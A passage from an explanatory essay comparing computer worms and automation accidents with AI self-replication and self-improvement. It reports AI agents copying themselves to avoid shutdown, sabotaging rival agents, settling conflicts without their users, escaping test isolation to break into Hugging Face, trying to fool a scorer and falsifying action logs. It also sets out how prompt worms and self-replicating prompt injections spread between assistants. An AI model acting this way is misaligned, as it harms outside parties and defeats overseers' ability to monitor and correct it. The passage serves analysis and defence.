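Zhou and Freeman had already conceded much of this. As Saxton notes, they describe the results as an upper bound because the targets required no login, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They and Kurtzer therefore largely agree about what happened in the experiment but disagree about whether it justifies a warning about next year. That depends mostly on how fast small models improve and on how many real devices are as poorly protected as the simulated ones. Kurtzer's more damaging point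 is that the targets had no password, because a worm has to get into a device before its other abilities matter.

His point about instructions matters less if the worry is criminals or hostile states, because anyone releasing an AI-driven worm would tell it to spread, as Morris did with his. It matters much more if the worry is an AI that escapes on its own initiative, since these experiments mostly measured what models can do when told to. The evidence on what they would do unprompted is mixed. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on something else learned of a coming shutdown and copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even as success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

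As of June, AI-made malware was less impressive outside the laboratory. A researcher told Axios that many of the examples seen so far "just aren't that good right now" (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

### Seven weeks instead of two minutes

Zhou and Freeman expect that an AI-driven worm on household devices would take days to double in number. If each doubling takes three days and the worm keeps finding new devices at a steady rate, it would need 48 days for 16 doublings, from one device to about 65,000. By the same simple calculation, Slammer took a little over two minutes, so the AI-driven worm would be about 30,000 times slower.

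Even the best-prepared defenders had less than a minute to respond to Slammer. The accounting firm's technician would make six or seven Friday visits before the slower worm reached 65,000 machines.

A worm's slow spread helps defenders only if they notice the worm. Air and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Mandiant that the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder. A worm that doubles every three days grows about tenfold in that time. Defenders may not notice it because, unlike Slammer, it does not clog the network.

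The three-day guess also assumes slow hardware. On servers with powerful GPUs, Palisade's agents made each copy in 30 to 60 minutes. If the copies kept finding easy targets and doubled in number every hour, 16 doublings would take 16 hours. But far fewer such servers exist, so the faster worm would run out of targets sooner. In the Toronto figures, half of a small network was infected in five days.

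### Worms made of text

A prompt worm avoids the hardware problem because it doesn't carry a model. It relies on prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text from an outsider, such as an email, as if it were instructions. If those instructions include passing the text on, and another AI system reads it, the text can spread.

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built an early example, Morris II, in 2024 and named it after the 1988 worm. It spread between AI email assistants when they used old messages to write new ones. In *AgentWorm* (2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues object that Morris II ran only on simplified assistants and never gained lasting control of them. Their worm targeted OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI agent, with more than 40,000 active installations. A single message could make an agent store the worm's instructions permanently and pass them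 to other agents it met.

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on a private test network, using five language models, and 63% of the attacks succeeded. The prompt worm spread from agent to agent for up to five hops. Slammer made identical copies of itself, flaws included, but this worm tended to get worse at spreading when agents passed it on in their own words, because each rewording lost some of the instructions.

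The worm is also easier to stop in principle. OpenClaw already had a sandbox setting that blocked the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public configurations they examined had turned on the controls that would break the cycle. In terms of the sufficiency claim, the engineering was good enough but those configurations weren't using it, as was the case at the accounting firm between Tuesday and Friday.

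OpenAI found similar weaknesses in its own models. On 25 September 2026 it disclosed what it called "self-replicating prompt injections", which an automated attacker called GPT-Red had found in June during the training of GPT-5.6. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) says the company likened them to a computer worm. In the simplest case, which was almost harmless, an assistant answered an email in Spanish, as the hidden text instructed, and quoted the entire message so that the next assistant to read the reply would do the same. In another case, described in CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a model preparing a spreadsheet deleted its report and copied the attack into a file. A third attack worked through the messaging service Slack.

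OpenAI had trained the attacker to look for text that a model would repeat, so the discovery shows that the models were vulnerable, not that such worms arise by accident. The company had seen none outside training, and those found in training affected only simulated tools. It now includes such attacks when training future models. CBINEWS says this could backfire by teaching models to carry out the attacks more discreetly, but offers no evidence that it has.

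A stranger case came from another OpenAI disclosure that month. AI agents on long tasks often write a summary of their work so that a later instance of the same model can continue. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in 27 cases during training, an unreleased model wrote summaries that acted as prompt injections on later instances, with no outside attacker involved. Summaries meant to pass on useful knowledge had also carried instructions that the developers did not want.

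### Do the copies improve themselves?

Code Red and Slammer never got better at spreading, but Zhou and Freeman found that an AI-driven worm might. When they let small models leave notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model on a new device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

In the logistic equation, this would raise *K*, the rate at which each infected machine infects others. If setting up the model were the only obstacle, going from 45% to 84% would multiply *K* by almost 1.9 and cut a three-day doubling time to about 1.6 days. Sixteen doublings would then take less than four weeks instead of seven. But the success rate can't exceed 100%, and even at that rate the doubling time would be about 1.35 days. The notes can therefore speed up the worm's spread only by a limited amount, and they don't make each round of improvement lead to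 a larger one.

The Toronto worm's copies also shared which machines were left to infect and any passwords they found. A stolen password is usually useless outside the network it came from, so this sharing is closer to gaining access to more machines than to an AI becoming more capable.

The worm also sometimes edited its own code after failing to attack or copy itself to a machine. Every later copy could inherit a useful edit. Guan and colleagues also argue that the software around a model, which manages its memory and tools, limits these systems more than the model does. If they are right, a worm that could rewrite this software well might improve considerably without changing the model's weights.

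That would be self-improvement in an ordinary sense, and perhaps in Ord's broad sense, but it would fall well short of Anthropic's definition. Palisade's results also suggest that the model matters more than Guan and colleagues allow. Air and colleagues used the same kind of supporting software for all three Claude models, and the success rate still rose from 6% to 81%. Anthropic produced that gain by training new models. To improve in this way, a worm would have to train new models on stolen machines, and none of these experiments had a worm try that.

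## How does automation run out of control when nobody intends harm?

The accountants' automatic replies filled the server because each reply was a new message that set off another reply. This is a feedback loop, in which a process's output becomes its input. The loop's behavior depends on its gain, the number of new events that each event sets off in one cycle. If the gain is below one, the activity dies away. If it is exactly one, as with the two email accounts, the activity continues until somebody stops it. If it is above one, the activity grows, as Slammer did in its first minute.

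A loop does little harm if someone notices it, understands it and can switch it off in time. In the best-known accidents, at least one of these steps took too long.

### Three numbers in a circle

The ARPANET, the US Defense Department's forerunner of the internet, relied on small computers called IMPs to pass traffic between sites. On 27 October 1980, nearly all of them lost contact with one another. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) describes the failure from inside Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company whose staff had to restore the network.

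An IMP could choose good routes only if it had information about which lines were working elsewhere. Each IMP therefore sent a short update at least once a minute, and every IMP that received a new update passed it to all its neighbours, including the one that had sent it. An update normally reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second. To keep old updates from circulating for ever, each update carried a number from 0 to 63, after which the count restarted at 0. An IMP discarded any update older than the last one it had accepted from the same source.

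Because the count started again after 63, a larger number did not always mean a later update. If two numbers were at most 32 apart, the IMPs treated the larger as later. Otherwise, they treated the smaller as later, because the count was presumed to have started again.

Rosen's best explanation of the accident is that faulty hardware twice lost a binary digit from an update numbered 44. In binary, 44 is 101100. Losing one digit turned it into 101000, which is 40, and losing another turned that into 001000, which is 8. The network then held the same update under three numbers, and the rule arranged them in a circle:

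- 40 is later than 8, because they are 32 apart.
- 44 is later than 40, because they are 4 apart.
- 8 is later than 44, because they are 36 apart.

An IMP that held update 8 accepted 40 as newer and passed it on, then did the same with 44, and then with 8 again. Every IMP did this, so each kept receiving the updates from its neighbours. Updates took priority over other work, so they used up most of the machines' processing time and memory. Soon the IMPs had no memory free for the short messages that neighbours exchanged to check the line between them, so they marked working lines as dead.

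The designers had tried to prevent an overload by letting each IMP create no more than a dozen updates a minute. The limit didn't help because IMP 50 had created all the updates behind the outage earlier, before it broke down, and it was off the network throughout. The engineers had also switched off a hardware check that should have caught lost digits, because most of its alarms were false and each one halted the machine.

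A restarted IMP ran well only until it rejoined the network and picked up the bad updates from its neighbours, much as machines cleaned of Code Red caught it again. Rosen's team found a remedy within an hour, which was to tell every IMP to ignore updates from IMP 50. But they had to send this instruction over the network they were trying to repair. It would normally have reached every IMP in minutes, but now it could take three or four hours. Motherboard, a technology news site, puts the whole outage at nearly four hours.

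The team decided to change the rule so that a number exactly 32 ahead no longer counted as later. Update 40 could then no longer replace update 8, which broke the circle. Rosen thought the network also needed a more general safeguard, an alarm that would detect any process using too much of a machine's capacity and put the machine into a state in which operators could reload it. Restarting all the IMPs at the same moment would have ended the outage at once.

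John Shoch and Jon Hupp had such a control when their own program went wrong at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). They were experimenting with what they called worms, programs that spread across idle office computers to share out work. *The "Worm" Programs* (1982) describes how they left a small one running overnight and found dozens of crashed machines in the morning. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted and was crashing each new machine it reached. The worm was designed to replace any machine it lost, so every crash set off a search for another. Shoch and Hupp had prepared a special message that ordered every copy to stop, and it worked, since their network, unlike Rosen's, was still carrying messages.

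### The flash crash

A loop can also run through other people's decisions. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Staff from the US stock and futures regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together and released their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

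One investor set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This rule looks cautious because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

At first, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. Such firms avoid holding much for long, so they soon began selling, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. These trades all counted as volume. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that the program responded to the rising volume by feeding more sell orders into the market.

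The 9% rule allows a rough calculation of the loop's gain. Suppose each contract the program sold led to 11 trades within the minute, including the program's own sale. The program would then sell 9% of 11, or 0.99 of a contract, in the next minute, and the loop would almost sustain itself. With 20 trades, the gain would be 1.8 and the selling would nearly double every minute. The real market had many other buyers and sellers, so this calculation shows only how the rule could amplify its own effects.

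An automatic rule at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Nobody could have worked out the cause in that time, but the pause interrupted the loop, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Individual shares had no such protection, and some briefly traded for a penny. Later that month the SEC described plans for trading pauses, known as circuit breakers, in any stock whose price moved too far.

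Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to placing futures orders that he meant to cancel, and US authorities argued that his orders on 6 May contributed to the crash. How much they contributed is disputed, but the selling program responded to volume as it was designed to.

### A missing brake and a faulty update

On 1 August 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones. The system should have stopped once the smaller orders added up to the amount the customer wanted. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed an eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new type of order accidentally switched that code on. Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares in 2005 without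 retesting the old code, so the server had no signal to stop and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The firm had no check that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the system when it malfunctioned. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. Knight had installed the software in stages over several days, but this did not reveal the fault because the orders that triggered it did not begin until 1 August. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges that it had lacked adequate safeguards.

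A single update, rather than a loop, triggered CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024. The company's security software runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates about new threats. This update made the software check a 21st item of data when the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to read it. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices crashed.

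That is over a hundred times the number that Slammer infected. A worm has to search for its victims, whereas an update service can already reach its customers' machines and has permission to change them. CrowdStrike now releases these updates in stages, trying each one on a small group of machines and widening the release only if those machines keep working. This takes longer, and an update about a new threat is most useful before the attack arrives.

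| Accident | Duration | Damage | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1980 | Several hours | Network unusable, no lasting harm | No alarm for a process using too many resources |
| Xerox PARC worm | Overnight | Dozens of crashed machines | Stop message, prepared in advance |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Minutes | More than 20,000 trades that exchanges later cancelled | Five-second futures halt; pauses for single stocks added later |
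| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | More than $460 million | No automatic halt |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes until withdrawal; about 99% of machines back within ten days | More than eight million crashed devices | Staged release added later |

The ARPANET engineers took up to an hour to find a remedy, Knight took 45 minutes to stop its orders, and CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its update. People did not respond much faster across these cases, which span 44 years, though three cases are too few to establish a rule. Meanwhile, delays had become more expensive. Knight lost about $10 million a minute. The futures exchange's pause and the Xerox stop message both worked without anyone having to understand the problem first.

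### Three agents and one server

AI agents can cause the same kind of accident. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

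The agents made the same mistake because they were copies of the same model in the same situation. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of a software project the same name. Identical agents can therefore all fail at once, as identical copies of CrowdStrike's software did.

The study's most striking experiment was less like the older accidents. The researchers had three copies of a Claude model rewrite a program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The agents got in each other's way, and agents of every model tested soon treated the interference as deliberate. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others', which gave the victims more reason to retaliate. Over four hours they disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another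 agent's. Anthropic describes some of the code as self-replicating malware.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent locked out the others or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, agents apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. But greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful, because the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace.

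In several Mythos 5 runs, agents with conflicting instructions held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The losers then abandoned their work, although their instructions still required it. The agents settled the conflict without asking the people who had given the instructions.

Much of what went wrong was ordinary. The agents had contradictory orders, no human supervision, and enough power over a shared server to lock each other out. Least privilege would have prevented some of the damage, since rewriting a program does not require the power to close other people's accounts. Letting only one agent change the program at a time would also have helped, and a human supervisor could have corrected the orders.

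But Knight's server could only keep sending orders, and could not disguise them as another broker's or disable its competitors. The agents kept finding new methods, so a safeguard against one kind of sabotage might have missed the next. They could also negotiate, which ended many of the conflicts but sometimes produced an agreement that no user had chosen. The experiment is weak evidence of how often such fights would happen in practice, because the researchers set up the conflict on purpose, though Anthropic says that behaviour in real use inspired the experiment.

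### The break-in at Hugging Face

Cooperation between agents in July 2026 did more damage than the fighting in Anthropic's experiment. OpenAI had given its agents hacking tests from a set called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the roughly 1,200 agents that got round their isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their makeshift message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

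Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents soon found a shortcut to the flags, but they had read a description of the test, and their messages show that they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained the wrong way. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked in order to make cheating pass as a real solution. METR concludes that this, rather than stealing answers, was the main apparent motive for attacking Hugging Face.

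The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the flags they already had would have passed, and the attack did not improve their scores.

METR's researchers had unusually good evidence, including about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. They had so much evidence that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. Their investigation also covered only the period up to 13 July. The numbers are therefore estimates, and the account of the motive is based on what the agents wrote.

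The message board formed a feedback loop. Agents posted discoveries, which made the board more useful to other agents, which then posted discoveries of their own. More than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message. When the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly took part.

On 12 July, activity fell from its peak because many of the agents' runs ended together, not because people stopped them. METR could not establish why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not known about the attack. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network. On 19 July a security alert led staff to investigate, and the same day agents gained full control of a research cluster.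 Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but didn't know what, whereas for much of July nobody at OpenAI was watching these agents closely enough to see the attack.

A security team would recognise most of OpenAI's failures. The barrier between agents was weak because they all used a shared service that had internet access even when the agents did not. OpenAI had a system that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. A team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident in early July did not know how serious it was. Hugging Face users had also left login credentials on the public internet.

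All this supports the view that bad engineering caused the incident, though patching software promptly would not have been enough, because some of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. It now requires such monitoring for tests of its more capable models that use tools. Staff no longer have to understand a problem before stopping it. After a severe alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

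Unlike the automation in the older accidents, the agents chose their own means. Nobody told them to attack another company, and the test did not require it. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false results in about 7% of the records it examined, all from small trials, and the reasoning it saw was about fooling the scorer rather than people. But a monitor that relies on such records would be unreliable if agents did this on a larger scale.

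The agents also organised themselves. One handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent hesitated because an action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer.

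No person intended this harm, but it was less clearly an accident than the ARPANET collapse. Agents wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but joined anyway. A few refused, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

These agents mostly ran on an unreleased research model with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could make attempts to compromise its infrastructure over 100 times rarer. The incident is therefore much better evidence of what agents can do together than of how often an ordinary assistant would behave this way.

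OpenAI had already erased the message board once, when staff rebuilt the shared service that agents had brought down through heavy use on 4 July. Staff also closed a known security hole and removed exposed credentials. After the tests resumed, an agent that was stuck on its task set up a new board on 8 July by a different method. On the ARPANET, by contrast, clearing the bad updates from every machine would have ended the outage, because IMP 50 was no longer there to send more.

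## Does self-improvement grow the way a worm spreads?

Slammer spread exponentially because each copy infected more than one new machine. The loop in which AI helps build better AI has a threshold too, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work out where it lies in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their model, each doubling of AI software above the threshold takes less time than the one before, whereas a worm doubles at a steady rate until it runs short of targets.

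Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. If software progress accelerates under these conditions, they call it a software intelligence explosion.

### Papers and copies

In the simplest version, a company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Each paper makes the software more efficient. After two papers, the same chips can run two researchers, which together write two papers a month.

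What happens next depends on how many papers the second doubling takes. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so it will take more than two. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months. If the third doubling then takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the work gets harder faster than the workforce grows. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle.

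Suppose instead that the second doubling takes three papers, and that the number of papers needed grows by half each time. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the third in a little over a month. The boundary between the two outcomes is when the number of papers needed doubles each time, so that every doubling of efficiency takes two months.

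A single number, *r*, describes the difference. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Doubling that effort doubles efficiency twice if *r* = 2, but raises it by only 62% if *r* = 0.7. AI systems also become more capable, not just more efficient, so Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's intellectual output as doubling efficiency would.

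The speed of the loop follows from *r* in two steps. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one. But the AI doing the work is now twice as efficient, so it gets through the work twice as fast. Therefore

time for the next doubling ÷ time for this one = 2^(1/r − 1)

This formula assumes that AI does all the research, that research effort rises in step with software efficiency, and that a shortage of chips for experiments never delays the work.

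### Starting from twelve months

Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months. The table gives the length of each doubling, in months, for three values of *r*.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 29 | 12 | 4.2 |
| All four | 79 | 48 | 31 |

At r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If that continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. The model can be used without believing this would happen. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. When a formula reaches infinity on some date, he takes it as a sign that something the formula leaves out must take over before then.

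Self-improvement that eventually fizzles can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and they guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress slowed substantially.

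### What a worm does instead

Only the middle column of the table resembles a worm's spread. In the simple calculation, Slammer's 16 doublings of 8.5 seconds each took 2 minutes and 16 seconds. If each doubling had taken 71% as long as the one before, as at r = 2, all 16 would have taken 29 seconds. At r = 0.7, they would have taken 47 minutes.

A worm dies out if each copy infects fewer than one new machine on average, but AI software with an *r* below 1 keeps improving, more and more slowly. Above the threshold, a more infectious worm has a shorter doubling time, but that time does not keep shrinking as the worm spreads. The AI-driven worms that left notes for later copies did speed up, but only until nearly every attempt to set up a new copy succeeded.

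For AI to follow the worm's curve from the start, *r* would have to stay almost exactly at 1, which looks like an unlikely coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest it could still happen if people put up barriers whenever progress seemed too fast and removed them whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the Covid pandemic.

The smooth formula also doesn't show how long each cycle of the loop takes. Ord calls this the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, disease and nuclear chain reactions. For Slammer it was seconds. For AI it depends on which part of the system is being improved. An agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but designing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades.

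Ord shows that however much each generation improves the AI, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. He thinks it is highly unlikely to shrink that far. If the generation time stops shrinking at some minimum, and each generation improves the AI by a fixed proportion, growth speeds up for a while, then settles into steady doubling at a much higher rate than before. Later it flattens as the remaining improvements run out. If Ord's sequence is right, self-improvement follows the worm's curve of steady doubling and then a plateau, but only after AI has taken over the research.

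### Which side of one?

People can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research, because human researchers face the same diminishing returns. They need to know how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson relied mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field to represent effort. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. At 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and at 2.4, it takes a third less time.

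Other fields gave central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that one kind of training needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. On balance, these estimates favor an explosion, but the research they cover is somewhat removed from today's language models. The image recognition figure also measures how much computing power it takes to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much it takes to run a trained one.

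In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to how such models add up research. If only the total amount mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and so separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given stock of chips produces on those tasks.

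An explosion then requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of *r*, which Tadepalli estimates at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

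An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about one input, the speed of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of about ten. When the simulations are ranked by that speed, none of the slowest fifth led to an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which many sceptics consider the main limit.

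### Can more thinking replace more computing?

Slammer's spread slowed when its copies competed for the same network connections. AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might compete in much the same way. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it, and a convincing test may require training a large model. If ten times as many researchers shared the same chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run their tests.

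Suppose a company gets ten times as much research labour but no more chips, and labour and computing matter equally. If each can fully replace the other, research effort rises 5.5-fold. Under a middle assumption that economists often use, effort is the square root of the product of labour and computing, so it rises 3.2-fold. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing, effort does not rise at all.

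The middle assumption also raises the threshold for acceleration to *r* = 2. Research effort rises by only 41% each time software efficiency doubles, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. Every doubling takes 12 months at *r* = 2, and progress would fizzle at 1.4, the central estimate for image recognition.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, which measures how readily one can replace the other. The estimate is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips, but if it is below 1, the chips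 limit research effort.

Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing. But companies were building larger models, so the cost of an experiment at the scale of the newest ones rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

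The two results come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, because they had that ratio only for OpenAI in 2024. They say it isn't obvious which version is correct. The choice matters because, in their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out an explosion unless ideas become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

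Much of the disagreement depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs need less compute, so the same chips can run more tests of a given size. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms also raise the standard that the next model has to meet, and if researchers must test their ideas near that standard, the number of useful tests stays the same. Researchers who could predict reliably from a model a thousandth of the size could run far more useful tests, but that number would also stay fixed unless their predictions kept improving.

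### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was direct evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research, though not on what would happen once AI did all of that research. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

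METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". The published estimate relies largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores, and it changes with how the index is used. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

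*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes far more than twice the labour. Better models come from better software and from more computing power for training, and METR is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain the acceleration. If the two had contributed equally before, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better software requires experiments as well as labour. Assuming software progress grows with the square root of labour, tripling it takes nine times the labour.

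Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, allows for uncertainty in the first step and gets a range of four to nine. She then raises her guess to about ten, because several months of faster research have already used up easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but the figure is close to Cotra's. Sceptics can also use the same arithmetic, since it implies that ten times the labour produced only twice the progress. Cotra adds that the speed-up from AI would have to keep growing just to sustain the new pace.

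Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR saw no bottlenecks likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't see the reasons for METR's judgement on the point that matters most for *r*.

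*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on AI speeding up research. Anthropic may simply have benefited from a new training method later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems at length before answering. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, whereas if AI assistance had caused a further acceleration, one might expect the industry's leading edge to have sped up twice, to four times the original rate.

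Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* gives this some support. It found that the earlier acceleration came at about the time of the first reasoning models, and it found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. So a change in training can speed up progress on benchmarks without AI having done the research. METR may still be right to credit AI, but its reasons are redacted.

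Another problem is that, as Ord points out, progress can look exponential on one reasonable measure of capability and linear on another. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in the usual ratings, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Gaining twice as many index points a year therefore doesn't necessarily mean that software efficiency is doubling twice as often. A year or two of faster progress also can't establish that doubling times will keep getting shorter, because a one-off rise to a new, steady rate looks the same at first.

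### OpenAI's loss curve

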